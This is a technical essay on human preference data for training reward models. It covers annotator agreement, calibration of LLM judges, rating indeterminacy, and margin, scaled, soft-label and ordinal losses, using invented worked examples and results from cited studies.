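Two judgements of the same pair sometimes differ even when the method stays the same. Bansal and colleagues measured this by checking how often one person's comparison matched the verdict of three others, with half a point if only one side called a tie. Agreement was 62.7%, compared with 63.1% between people's ratings and comparisons in the table above, scored the same way. Changing the method therefore seems to have added little to the usual disagreement between people, although the two figures may combine annotators differently.

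Both figures are also low, since chance would give roughly 55%. All the responses came from one model, and people rated about 80% of them above 4, so they were often similar in quality. Bansal and colleagues found that the inconsistent pairs were closer in quality, and that people disagreed more about them in direct comparisons.

Direct comparisons can contradict one another, so they are also an imperfect standard for ratings. Using Llama 3 models as judges on UltraFeedback, Tripathi and colleagues found that 7.6% of samples for the larger model and 10.8% for the smaller one broke the rule that if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures such contradictions by the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent order, which is one for a cycle of three answers.

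Wang, Song and colleagues found a contradiction in 11.7% of groups of four responses when GPT-4o was the judge, and in 2.8% when they added up its probabilities over both orders of presentation before choosing a verdict. Most of the contradictions involved ties, such as A equal to B and B equal to C, but A better than C. This pattern can be sensible. If the responses are worth 3.6, 3.3 and 3.0, and a judge notices only differences of at least half a point, A will tie with B and B with C, but A will beat C.

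## What would it mean for a score to be calibrated?

Testing whether a score is calibrated requires a decision about what quantity it is supposed to state, and for a graded preference score there are three candidates. If a judge gives answer A a score of 0.9 over answer B, the 0.9 could mean:

- that A is much better than B (strength)
- that the judge is 90% sure A is better (certainty)
- that 90% of people would prefer A (share).

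The three often go together, because a big improvement is usually easy to see and most people welcome it. But they can separate:

| First and second answer | Strength | Each rater's certainty | Share preferring the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same text without and with a spelling mistake | Tiny | High | Nearly everyone |
| A safe and a dangerous drug dose, rated by pharmacists | Very large | High | Nearly everyone |
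| The same two doses, rated by people who don't know the drug | Very large | Low | About half |
| A rude joke and a polite one, when readers are split on rudeness | Large for each reader, in opposite directions | High | About half |

Preference scores measure different things. "Slightly better" in HelpSteer2-Preference describes the strength of a preference, while the percentages in system-level probabilistic assessment express certainty. The probability that an LLM judge gives to "1" over "2" looks like certainty, but a developer who uses it as a training target for a Bradley–Terry reward model is treating it as the share of comparisons that the first response would win.

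If a score expresses how certain a rater is, calibrating it also requires deciding what counts as a right choice. A rater who is "80% sure" on many pairs should be right on 80% of them, but "right" could mean that the facts support the choice, that most people agree with it, or that the rater would make it again.

### When choices reveal strength

The Bradley–Terry formula converts the share of people who choose an answer into a reward gap. Whether that gap also measures strength depends on why people's choices vary. Suppose each answer has a worth *u* to raters, and random variation of typical size *s* affects each comparison. If the variation follows a logistic curve, then

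$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{u_A - u_B}{s}\right)$$

The reward gap is therefore the difference in worth divided by *s*. If *s* is the same for every pair, a gap twice as large means an improvement twice as large. If *s* varies, the gap mixes strength with how easy the difference is to see, as in these invented cases:

| Improvement | Difference in worth | Variation (*s*) | Reward gap | Share preferring it |
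|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistake corrected | 0.2 | 0.05 | 4 | 98% |
| Dangerous advice corrected | 20 | 5 | 4 | 98% |
| Explanation made clearer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% |

The first two rows follow an example from *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025). Nearly everyone would choose the corrected version in both cases, so Bradley–Terry assigns the two corrections equal importance. The clearer explanation is worth five times as much as the corrected spelling, but its reward gap is only a quarter as large.

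Whitfill and Slocum add that most datasets contain only one comparison of any given pair, so a frequency can't be observed for a single pair. A reward model can, however, combine information from similar pairs. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, show this for a reward that is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and answer. Training is then a logistic regression on the differences in features, and choices on similar pairs substitute for repeated choices on one pair. This can recover the share, but the problem of varying *s* remains.

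Bradley–Terry also fails when preferences form cycles, and there it gets even the share wrong. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the preference score of a pair as the log-odds of the choice, log(*P*/(1 − *P*)), so the score measures only the share. Its model gives each answer a list of coordinates instead of one reward. The simplest version uses two coordinates, which can be drawn as an arrow on a flat surface. The score of A over B is then the product of the lengths of the two answers' arrows and the sine of the angle from A to B.

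If A, B and C have arrows of length 1 at 0°, 120° and 240°, then A scores 0.87 over B, B scores 0.87 over C, and C scores 0.87 over A. People would prefer each answer to the next 70% of the time. In tests on cyclic preferences, Zhang and colleagues' model was almost always right, while Bradley–Terry reward models did no better than guessing.

### Trade-offs that choices can't settle

The strength of a preference matters when a developer can't improve everything at once. Whitfill and Slocum describe two models that differ on three prompts. Model A avoids a critical medical error on one, an improvement worth 100. Model B has better spelling and style on the other two, improvements worth 0.2 each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but Model A is far better overall.

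No training method that uses only comparisons of which answer is better can always find the best model. The proof uses two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to the first, and Model 2 gives the better answer to the second. Two developers agree on which answers are better, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other cares more about the second. Their comparison data are identical, so any method must choose the same model for both, and that model will be the wrong one for one of them.

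The result applies to choices between two answers to the same prompt, recorded without random variation. If choices varied randomly, with the same *s* for every pair, their frequencies would reveal the missing strengths. Other choices could supply them too. For example, picking Model A over Model B as a whole settles the trade-off without any numbers. But comparing whole models is slow, and Whitfill and Slocum suggest that deciding between two chatbots might take someone weeks.

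### Asking for the size of an improvement

Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five labelers how much they would hypothetically pay to get the better of two answers in place of the other. The labelers compared more than 25,000 pairs of answers, taken from Anthropic's early preference data and from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models. They reported that stating a price took about 6–10% longer than just choosing the better answer.

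Whitfill and Slocum argue that points on a Likert-style scale have no fixed size, whereas $5 is worth five times as much as $1. This assumes that an extra dollar always has the same value to the labeler. They also divided each labeler's prices by that labeler's standard deviation, so that labelers who named high prices wouldn't dominate. The resulting scores are no longer in dollars, and if a labeler happened to see more serious errors, the division would shrink the scores for those errors.

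In one randomly chosen pair of answers with a high score, 6.34 standard deviations, one answer listed common data structures and the other was just a spreadsheet error message. In a pair with a low score, 0.13 standard deviations, both answers explained "nuclear family" accurately, and one was a little more formal.

Whitfill and Slocum also tested the prices more systematically, with mixed success. They found that the distribution of prices had a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic curve, and treated this as evidence against Bradley–Terry. But Bradley–Terry requires a logistic curve only for the random variation within a pair. The reward gaps across pairs can follow any distribution, because they depend on which pairs the dataset contains.

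They then compared a model trained on prices with one trained on choices. On new pairs, the first model's squared error in predicting the prices was 56% lower. This shows that the prices aren't pure noise, but the comparison favors the first model because it was trained to minimize this error. Neither check tests whether two labelers put a similar price on the same pair.

The best evidence comes from a small experiment in which labelers judged two models that differed on only three prompts. They chose between the two answers to each prompt and priced them, then said which model they preferred overall. A method that used the prices picked the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for a method that used only the choices. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, where the price-based method was right 92% of the time and the choice-based method 33%. These figures add up to more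 than 100% because either pick counted as right when the labeler was indifferent. Without those ties, the price-based method was right in about 32 cases and the choice-based method in 4.

This comes close to directly testing calibration for strength, because it checks whether one large improvement outweighs two small ones. But the same people gave the prices and the overall verdicts, and they may have tried to keep them consistent.

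### Testing a probability against people's choices

When a score represents the share of people who would prefer an answer, researchers usually test calibration by grouping pairs of answers by the judge's predicted probability. They then compare each group's average prediction with how often people chose the answer the judge favored. A reliability diagram plots this observed frequency against the average prediction. A calibrated judge's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident judge's points lie below it.

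Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by the size of each group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\,\bar{p}_b - \bar{o}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of pairs in group *b*, *N* is the total, $\bar{p}_b$ is the average prediction and $\bar{o}_b$ is the observed share. The following figures are invented:

| Average prediction | Pairs | Observed share | Gap | Prediction after correction |
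|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 100 | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| 0.65 | 150 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| 0.75 | 200 | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| 0.85 | 250 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 300 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.81 |

The ECE is 0.002 + 0.011 + 0.024 + 0.038 + 0.042, or about 0.12. The judge is overconfident in every group. The last column shows the effect of temperature scaling, explained below.

Small samples inflate the ECE because chance differences in either direction count as error. With 100 pairs in a group and a true share of 70%, even a perfectly calibrated judge would show a gap of about 0.04 on average.

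A judge can also have a low ECE without being useful. In the cycle above, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards are all equal, so the predicted probability is 50% for every pair. If the answers appear in random order, the first one wins half the time and the ECE is 0, although the true shares are 70% and 30%.

If each pair has only one human choice, the ECE also can't show whether a score reflects the share of people who prefer an answer or the judge's certainty about which answer people prefer. Suppose the judge gives its favorite answer 70% in a set of pairs, and people choose that answer in 70% of them. People may be split 70 to 30 on every pair, so that the score matches a real division of opinion. Or they may be unanimous on every pair and agree with the judge on 70% of them, in which case the score reflects only the judge's uncertainty. Collecting several human choices per pair would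 distinguish the two cases.

### Testing and correcting ratings

For ratings, the simplest test is the mean offset, which is the judge's average score minus people's average score for the same outputs. The 0.31-point overrating of toxicity on the −3 to 3 scale in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment is a mean offset. It can hide large errors that cancel out, as in this invented example with equally many outputs at each score:

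| Judge's score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's average rating | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Straight-line correction | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Isotonic correction | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.1 |

The judge rates the best outputs 0.9 too high and the worst ones 1.0 too low, although its mean offset is only 0.08. Comparing the averages at each score shows these errors.

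A developer with some human ratings can use them to correct the judge's scores. Linear regression finds the straight line that best predicts people's ratings from the judge's, here 1.39 plus 0.51 times the score. Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting step function that never decreases as the judge's score rises. Here it gives scores of 2 and 3 the same corrected value, because people rated the outputs that got a 3 slightly lower than those that got a 2. Linear regression needs fewer human ratings, but isotonic regression can correct a scale whose points are unevenly spaced.

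Temperature scaling is the equivalent for probabilities. It divides the log-odds by a constant *T*. The developer picks the *T* that makes a set of human choices most probable. In the table of predictions above, a *T* of 2 turns 0.95 into 0.81 and 0.75 into 0.63, and lowers the ECE to almost 0.

A single *T* works there because the judge exaggerates all its log-odds by the same factor. If a judge were overconfident when it favors the longer answer and underconfident when it favors the shorter one, no single *T* would fix both errors.

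Temperature scaling never changes which answer the judge prefers, and a rising straight line never changes the order of its ratings. These corrections therefore make no difference to a developer who only needs a chosen and a rejected answer. They matter to developers who set a threshold or use the probability itself as a training target. For training targets, temperature scaling preserves differences that the clamping in *Constitutional AI* removes. A *T* of about 11 would also turn 0.99 into 0.60, but it would give 0.90 a lower value, whereas clamping gives both the same value.

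### How closely LLM judges match people

Accuracy doesn't show whether a judge's probabilities are calibrated. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) note in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that validations seldom compare the full distribution of a judge's ratings with that of human ratings. Most combine the human ratings into a single answer and measure how often the judge gives it.

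The available evidence suggests overconfidence. For example, Elangovan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 3 label the same items repeatedly in a classification task. In one dataset, human labelers disagreed most on 16% of the items, where no more than three of five gave the same label. On those items, chance-corrected agreement was 0.04 among the people and 0.93 among the model's own labels. The sampling settings exaggerate this contrast because they dropped the least likely labels, so a label with a probability of 80% would have appeared every time. Still, a judge whose probabilities followed human opinion would have varied much more on these items than on the ones where people agreed.

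Qwen3-235B also usually put all its measured probability on one level when it reasoned before rating. Those probabilities would be calibrated to the share of people who choose each level only if people nearly always agreed on the exact level, and HelpSteer2's annotators did not.

Stated ratings can be far off too. In *LLM-Rubric*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to predict how satisfied users would be with conversations about computer problems, on a scale from 1 to 4. On 223 real conversations, its expected score had a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.90 points, compared with 0.82 for giving every conversation the average human rating from the training data. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and the 2026 experiment by Vaugrante and Hagendorff found average errors of only about half a point on a seven-point scale, but that experiment used ratings of sentiment and toxicity,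 which may be easier to rate than a user's satisfaction.

### Modeling individual raters

Applying one correction to all raters assumes that they use the scale in the same way. Hashemi and colleagues' 24 professional annotators used it differently, with some giving far more high ratings than others. LLM-Rubric therefore predicts the rating that a particular annotator would give.

Hashemi and colleagues' method has two steps. First, GPT-3.5 answers nine questions about a conversation, covering qualities such as naturalness, citations, conciseness and overall satisfaction, and the system records the probability of each possible answer. Second, a small neural network turns these probabilities into a distribution over a given annotator's ratings. Some of the network's weights are shared across annotators and others are specific to one annotator, so it can learn that one person rarely gives a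 4 and that another cares mainly about citations. They trained the network on 741 sets of ratings of simulated conversations.

| Prediction of satisfaction, real conversations | Typical error | Correlation with annotators |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's most likely rating | 1.19 | 0.11 |
| GPT-3.5's expected rating | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Correction using the satisfaction question only | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| LLM-Rubric without annotators' own weights | 0.60 | 0.20 |
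| LLM-Rubric | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Correcting the satisfaction question alone helped only a little. The other eight questions added information that rescaling GPT-3.5's satisfaction rating could not have recovered. Removing the question about whether citations were present did the most damage, lowering the correlation from 0.35 to 0.08.

But the errors and correlations are hard to reconcile. On the simulated conversations, a constant guess had an error of 0.82, while LLM-Rubric had an error of 0.40 and a correlation of 0.40. A prediction with that correlation should have an error of at least 0.82 × √(1 − 0.40²), or 0.75. Unless Hashemi and colleagues computed LLM-Rubric's error and correlation on different groupings of the data, one of the two must be wrong. This casts some doubt on the claim that LLM-Rubric halves the error.

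They also tested calibration directly, using a smoothed version of ECE that gives nearby predictions more weight instead of sorting them into fixed groups. The error was below 0.05 for each of the four ratings on simulated conversations that the network hadn't seen. For example, when the network assigned a 30% probability to a rating of 4, the annotator gave a 4 about 30% of the time.

Another of their experiments separates two ways in which annotators differ. The network predicted each annotator's overall satisfaction from that person's answers to the other eight questions. With the same weights for everyone, its predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.58. Adding an isotonic correction for each annotator raised the correlation to 0.65, and using separate weights for each annotator instead raised it to 0.72. About half of the total improvement therefore came from accounting for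 how people use the numbers, and the rest from accounting for how they weigh the criteria.

Later work on rubrics has tended to keep the scoring procedure fixed. *Rulers* (2026), which *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites alongside LLM-Rubric, proposes "locked rubrics" and scores anchored in evidence. A locked rubric can make a judge more consistent, but it can't by itself represent reasonable disagreement among annotators.

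### When more than one rating is reasonable

A single person may also think two ratings fit equally well. For example, a careful rater could defend either a 3 or a 4 when choosing between UltraFeedback's "slight" and "minor" deviations. Guerdan and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy. It arises when the instructions are vague or the item lacks context, and it differs from both disagreement between raters and carelessness.

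Most rating tasks force the rater to choose one option, even if several seem reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking instead for a response set, meaning every option the rater considers reasonable. They prove that forced choices generally can't reveal the response sets, however many raters take part.

Suppose that 50% of raters call a comment toxic. They may be evenly split, with every rater sure of their answer. Or 35% may think it is clearly toxic and 35% clearly not, while 30% think either answer is reasonable and choose at random. Both cases produce the same forced choices, but the share of raters who find "toxic" a reasonable answer is 50% in the first and 65% in the second. A moderator who wants to remove comments for which this share is above 60% would remove the comment only in the second case.

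The exception is a task that has an option for every possible response set. A yes-or-no question needs only an added "maybe" that raters are told to use when both answers are reasonable. A five-level rating scale would need 31 options, or 15 if the levels in a set must be next to each other, so it is easier to let raters tick several levels. The framework covers only discrete scales, but raters using a slider could mark a range instead.

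Indeterminacy affects judge validation because people and language models may resolve it differently. People and a judge may both find "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable, but they will appear to disagree if the people usually choose "not toxic" and the judge usually chooses "toxic". In tests on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that validating judges with forced choices could select one that performed up to 31% worse than the judge selected with response sets.

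An earlier version of their toxicity experiment shows how much the results depend on information that forced choices don't provide. The dataset, Civil Comments, contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how many raters who hadn't chosen "toxic" would still have considered that label reasonable. For each assumption, they measured how often a judge's ratings and the human ratings led to the same decision about removing a comment.

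| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Small | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Claude is a much better judge than Mistral at 0% but a much worse one at 40%. The assumption matters so much because it changes which comments reach the 50% threshold for removal. At 0%, half the raters must call a comment toxic, but at 40%, one in six is enough, because 40% of the other five-sixths would add another third. Mistral may therefore have a perfect score only because it calls nearly everything toxic. The experiment doesn't establish which judge is better, but it is a good reason to collect response sets from at least some raters.

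Disagreement between people can also make a judge look better than it is. In Elangovan and colleagues' data, people agreed with one another at 0.70 overall, and Claude Sonnet 3's majority label agreed with the human majority at 0.72, which suggests that the model is as good as a person. But the model's agreement with the human majority was only 0.83 on the 58% of items where all five people agreed, compared with 1.00 among the people themselves, while on the items that divided people most it was 0.37, compared with 0.04.

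This comparison favors the model on disputed items, because a majority is less noisy than the individuals in it. It favors people on undisputed items, where they score perfectly because of how the researchers selected those items. But the 0.83 still reflects real errors, since the undisputed items had a clear answer. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement separately for items on which people agree and items on which they don't.

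## How does training use the degree of preference, and does it help?

When a rater marks one answer "significantly better" than another, the standard Bradley–Terry loss uses only the choice, not the degree of preference. Developers have tried five ways to use both. One is to train the reward model on ratings and take the difference between two predicted ratings as the degree. The other four keep the comparison but change the loss. They subtract a margin from the reward gap, multiply the loss by the degree, replace the choice with a probability, or learn how large a reward gap each written level represents.

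### Predicting the ratings

A regression reward model has the same design as a Bradley–Terry one, but it is trained to predict the rating itself. If an answer has a rating of *s* and the model gives it a reward of *r*, the loss is (*r* − *s*)².

Suppose raters gave two answers a 4 and a 1, and the model predicts 3 and 2. The total squared error is 1 + 1 = 2. If the model predicts 13 and 12 instead, the gap between its predictions is the same, but the error is 81 + 121 = 202. Regression therefore fixes the level of the rewards as well as the gaps between them, so a developer can compare rewards across prompts.

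This approach also has the same weaknesses as averaged ratings, because squared error treats every step on the scale as equally large and is lowest when the model predicts the raters' mean. Two answers with the same rating don't train the model to score either one higher.

### Adding the degree to a comparison

Let Δ be the reward of the chosen answer minus the reward of the rejected one. The plain loss is −log σ(Δ). For *Llama 2*, Meta's researchers subtracted a margin *m* that depends on the degree:

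$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta - m)$$

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the margins in one version as 3, 2, 1 and 0, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better". A "significantly better" pair then needs a gap of 4 to reach the loss that the plain formula gives at a gap of 1.

For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues moved the degree outside the logarithm:

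$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma(\Delta)$$

Here *m* is 3 for "much better", 2 for "better" and 1 for "slightly better". A "much better" pair therefore counts as if it appeared in the data three times.

Soft labels replace the choice with a probability *p*, as Gunter and colleagues did for Apple's language models in 2024:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

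The slope of this loss is σ(Δ) − *p*, which is zero when the model's predicted probability, σ(Δ), equals *p*. Each label therefore sets a target for the gap Δ of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Afsharrad and colleagues give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example labels for four degrees of preference, which correspond to target gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62.

The fifth method, ordinal regression, works like the ordered probit model for ratings, in which the level a rater picks depends on which thresholds an opinion passes. Afsharrad and colleagues apply the idea to comparisons, with a logistic curve in place of the normal one. The probability that a rater records level *k* or higher is

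$$P(\text{level} \ge k) = \sigma(\Delta - \zeta_k)$$

where $\zeta_k$ is the threshold for that level. The probability of exactly level *k* is the difference between the values for *k* and for the next level up. Here Δ is the first answer's reward minus the second's, since the recorded level also covers preferences for the second answer and ties. With invented thresholds at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±2.5, a gap of 1 gives these probabilities:

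| Level | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 (tie) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The loss is the negative log probability of the level the rater recorded. Training adjusts the thresholds together with the reward model, so nobody has to decide in advance how much more "significantly better" means than "better".

For the top level, the ordinal loss is −log σ(Δ − ζ), which is the margin loss with a learned margin. The two losses differ at lower levels. With the thresholds above, the ordinal loss for a "slightly better" pair is lowest when the gap is 1, halfway between 0.5 and 1.5. A larger gap raises this loss because it shifts probability from "slightly better" to "better". The margin loss always falls as the gap grows, even for pairs that differ only slightly.

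### One pair under each loss

For a "significantly better" pair where the model currently has a gap of 1, the table also shows the push, which is how fast the loss falls as the gap widens. A negative push means training narrows the gap.

| Method | Loss at a gap of 1 | Push at a gap of 1 | Push at a gap of 4 | Best gap for this pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.313 | 0.27 | 0.02 | No limit |
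| Margin of 3 | 2.127 | 0.88 | 0.27 | No limit |
| Scaled by 3 | 0.940 | 0.81 | 0.05 | No limit |
| Soft label of 0.95 | 0.363 | 0.22 | −0.03 | 2.94 |
| Ordinal, top threshold at 2.5 | 1.701 | 0.82 | 0.18 | No limit |

The losses aren't comparable between methods, but the pushes show how each method treats the pair. Scaling triples the pair's influence at every gap without changing which gap is best. A margin has about the same effect as scaling at a gap of 1, but it keeps pushing at gaps well beyond where the plain loss has almost stopped. The soft label pushes less than the plain loss, and its push reverses once the gap passes 2.94.

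Wang, Bukharin and colleagues object that the margin loss is high even though the model already ranks this pair correctly, and suggest that this can lead the model away from its correct predictions. That could happen only indirectly. The loss on this pair always pushes the gap wider in the right direction, but all pairs share one network, so a strong push on one can disturb the others.

Scaling penalizes serious mistakes more than a margin does. If the model scores the preferred response 3 points below the other on a "much better" pair, the loss is 9.15 with scaling, 6.00 with a margin and 3.05 with the plain formula. The larger penalty is useful if the label is right but harmful if it is wrong. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues argue that annotators make fewer errors on strong preferences than on slight ones, so scaling shifts weight toward the more reliable labels.

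### When raters disagree

The methods also handle disagreement among raters differently. Suppose 100 raters judge the same pair, 75 prefer A, 25 prefer B, and all of them say "significantly better". Setting the total slope of each loss to zero gives its best-fitting gap.

| Method | Best-fitting gap | Share preferring A, by the Bradley–Terry formula |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.10 | 75% |
| Scaled by 3 | 1.10 | 75% |
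| Soft label of 0.95 | 0.97 | 72.5% |
| Margin of 3 | 3.70 | 98% |

The margin turns a three-quarters majority into near-unanimity, so the reward gap no longer reflects how many people prefer A. Scaling preserves the share here because both sides expressed the same degree of preference. If the 25 people who preferred B had said only "slightly better", their votes would count a third as much, the best gap would be 2.20, and the formula would give a share of 90%. That figure combines how many people prefer A with how strongly people on each side feel.

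Whether such inflation is harmful depends on what the gap is supposed to measure. In reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength β for departing from a reference model, the ideal odds between two answers that are equally common under that model are $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where Δ is the gap. With β at 1, a gap of 1.10 gives odds of 3 to 1 in favor of A, and a gap of 3.70 gives about 40 to 1. Odds of 40 to 1 are appropriate if A is a large improvement that a quarter of raters failed to notice, but not if those raters have different tastes.

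Soft labels are easier to justify when the probability attached to a level matches the share of people who agree. If 75% of people prefer one response to another and every rater could record "0.75", the average label would be the same as with yes-or-no choices. But the labels would no longer vary by chance, so the model would need fewer of them. Afsharrad and colleagues class the method in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback: Wisdom of the Crowd* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) as a soft-label method.

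The labels of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 are guesses, but a developer could replace them with measurements. If several raters judge each pair, the developer need only count how often a second rater makes the same choice as one who said "significantly better". If that happened 85% of the time, a label of 0.95 would overstate the agreement.

### Margins in practice

Meta's researchers trained Llama 2's helpfulness reward model with the plain loss, with a small set of margins, and with a large set. The margins improved accuracy on pairs whose answers were far apart in quality, and the larger set improved it more. The margins also made the rewards more extreme and split them into two groups, and the larger set widened this split, as the calculation above predicts. The test measured only how well the reward model ranked answers, not whether a language model trained on those rewards became better.

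Meta later dropped the margin because it helped less as the dataset grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). One possible reason is that a larger dataset contains more pairs of a similar kind, so the model can already learn which improvements are large from how often each kind of response is chosen. Meta still removed pairs with similar responses before training, much as Anthropic had filtered out near-ties.

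Margins can also come from a model's scores. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023) compares a constant margin for all machine-generated pairs with margins based on GPT-4's scores for each pair. The two reward models differed little in reranking answers, but their rewards were distributed differently. The paper suggests that scores for individual pairs can help keep a reward model from favoring the style and length of machine-written answers.

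*Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) avoids the cost of annotation by setting each margin from the reward model's own confidence, and reports gains in accuracy and on downstream tasks. These margins add no new judgement of how much better an answer is. If the model is confidently wrong about a type of answer, its margins will be wrong too.

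### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

Most comparisons of regression and Bradley–Terry training use different data for each method, so the data could explain any difference in results. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had both ratings and graded comparisons for the same HelpSteer2 answers. They trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and measured accuracy (%) on RewardBench. The last column shows results for Bradley–Terry models that started from the regression model instead of the original Llama.

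| Training | From Llama | From the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on five attributes | 92.4 | – |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 | – |
| Bradley–Terry, plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Bradley–Terry, margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry, scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

They conclude that the choice between ratings and comparisons matters little if the training loss uses all the information in the annotations. The best model of each kind scored about the same, 93.0 and 92.7. Compared with the plain loss, the margin added nothing from the first starting point and 0.3 points from the second, while scaling added 1.2 and 1.0 points.

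These differences are small for a benchmark of 2,985 tasks. If every task counted equally, an accuracy of 92% would have a standard error of about 0.5 points, though comparing models on the same tasks reduces the uncertainty somewhat. The researchers evaluated up to four checkpoints from each training run and reported the one with the highest RewardBench score. The plain loss did best at the highest learning rate they tried, so a wider search might have narrowed its gap with the scaled loss. But the scaled loss scored higher from both starting points, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

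Combining ratings and comparisons worked best. Training the regression model further on comparisons with the scaled loss gave 93.7. When the researchers instead converted the ratings into comparisons for this second stage, the score was 92.9, no better than regression alone. Comparisons therefore seem to contain information that the ratings lack, as expected given that many pairs had equal ratings but a consistent preference. Reversing the two stages gave only 92.2. Bradley–Terry rewards can lie far outside the range from 0 to 4, so regression then starts with very large errors.

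The two kinds of model also suit different uses. The regression model's scores usually stay between 0 and 4 and keep the meaning of the levels, so a developer can discard every answer below 3. The best Bradley–Terry model's rewards on RewardBench ran from −33.5 to 2.7, and an answer with a reward of −15 was equally likely to be the better or worse one in its pair. A developer can use such rewards to pick the best of ten answers to one prompt, but not to tell whether any of them is good.

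### Learned thresholds against hand-set numbers

Afsharrad and colleagues argue that margins, weights and soft labels lack a model of how people choose a level of preference, and that developers have to pick their values by hand. They compared these methods with ordinal regression on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, using the small models Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B. In the "symmetric" version, the thresholds for preferring the first or the second answer to a given degree are the same size.

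Each cell shows the average score on RewardBench and then on RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models can detect subtle differences and whether style biases their scores. The bottom row is the mean of the six settings.

| Data and model | Margin | Scaled | Soft labels | Symmetric ordinal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 0.802 / 0.657 | 0.757 / 0.621 | 0.722 / 0.588 | 0.843 / 0.651 |
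| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 0.749 / 0.607 | 0.800 / 0.630 | 0.694 / 0.535 | 0.779 / 0.647 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 0.768 / 0.625 | 0.781 / 0.605 | 0.807 / 0.627 | 0.768 / 0.637 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 0.771 / 0.650 | 0.781 / 0.673 | 0.805 / 0.671 | 0.807 / 0.676 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 0.727 / 0.620 | 0.756 / 0.584 | 0.699 / 0.583 | 0.749 / 0.601 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 0.707 / 0.609 | 0.730 / 0.607 | 0.700 / 0.587 | 0.764 / 0.615 |
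| Mean | 0.754 / 0.628 | 0.768 / 0.620 | 0.738 / 0.599 | 0.785 / 0.638 |

The symmetric ordinal model has the highest mean on both benchmarks, but the paper's claim that the ordinal methods consistently match or exceed the others is too strong. The symmetric model comes first in 7 of the 12 comparisons. Margins beat it on RM-Bench in two settings, including HelpSteer2 with Llama, where the symmetric model has its largest lead on RewardBench. On RewardBench with Zephyr and HelpSteer2, the symmetric model ties with margins for last place.

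The two other ordinal versions did worse. One learns separate thresholds for the two directions and averages 0.751 on RewardBench and 0.601 on RM-Bench, below margins on both. It has only three more parameters than the symmetric version and could learn the same thresholds, so its much lower scores suggest that either training was unstable or results vary a lot between runs. The other, called all-threshold, adds a penalty for every threshold that the gap is on the wrong side of. As printed, its formula gives "slightly better" for the first answer the same target interval as a tie, so its results may not be a fair test of the idea.

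Afsharrad and colleagues trained each model with a single random seed, so they did not directly measure how much results vary between runs. In a later experiment, they deliberately moved 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the labels by one level and got RewardBench averages of 0.828, 0.829, 0.808 and 0.846. More label noise should not improve the results, so much of this spread of 0.038 probably comes from chance differences between runs. The ordinal model's lead over margins with Llama and HelpSteer2 is 0.041, only slightly larger than that spread.

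The number of passes through the data may also have favored the ordinal models. Afsharrad and colleagues made eight passes, whereas Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found that Bradley–Terry models overfitted after one pass through the HelpSteer2 comparisons. Choosing the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy limits overfitting but may not remove it.

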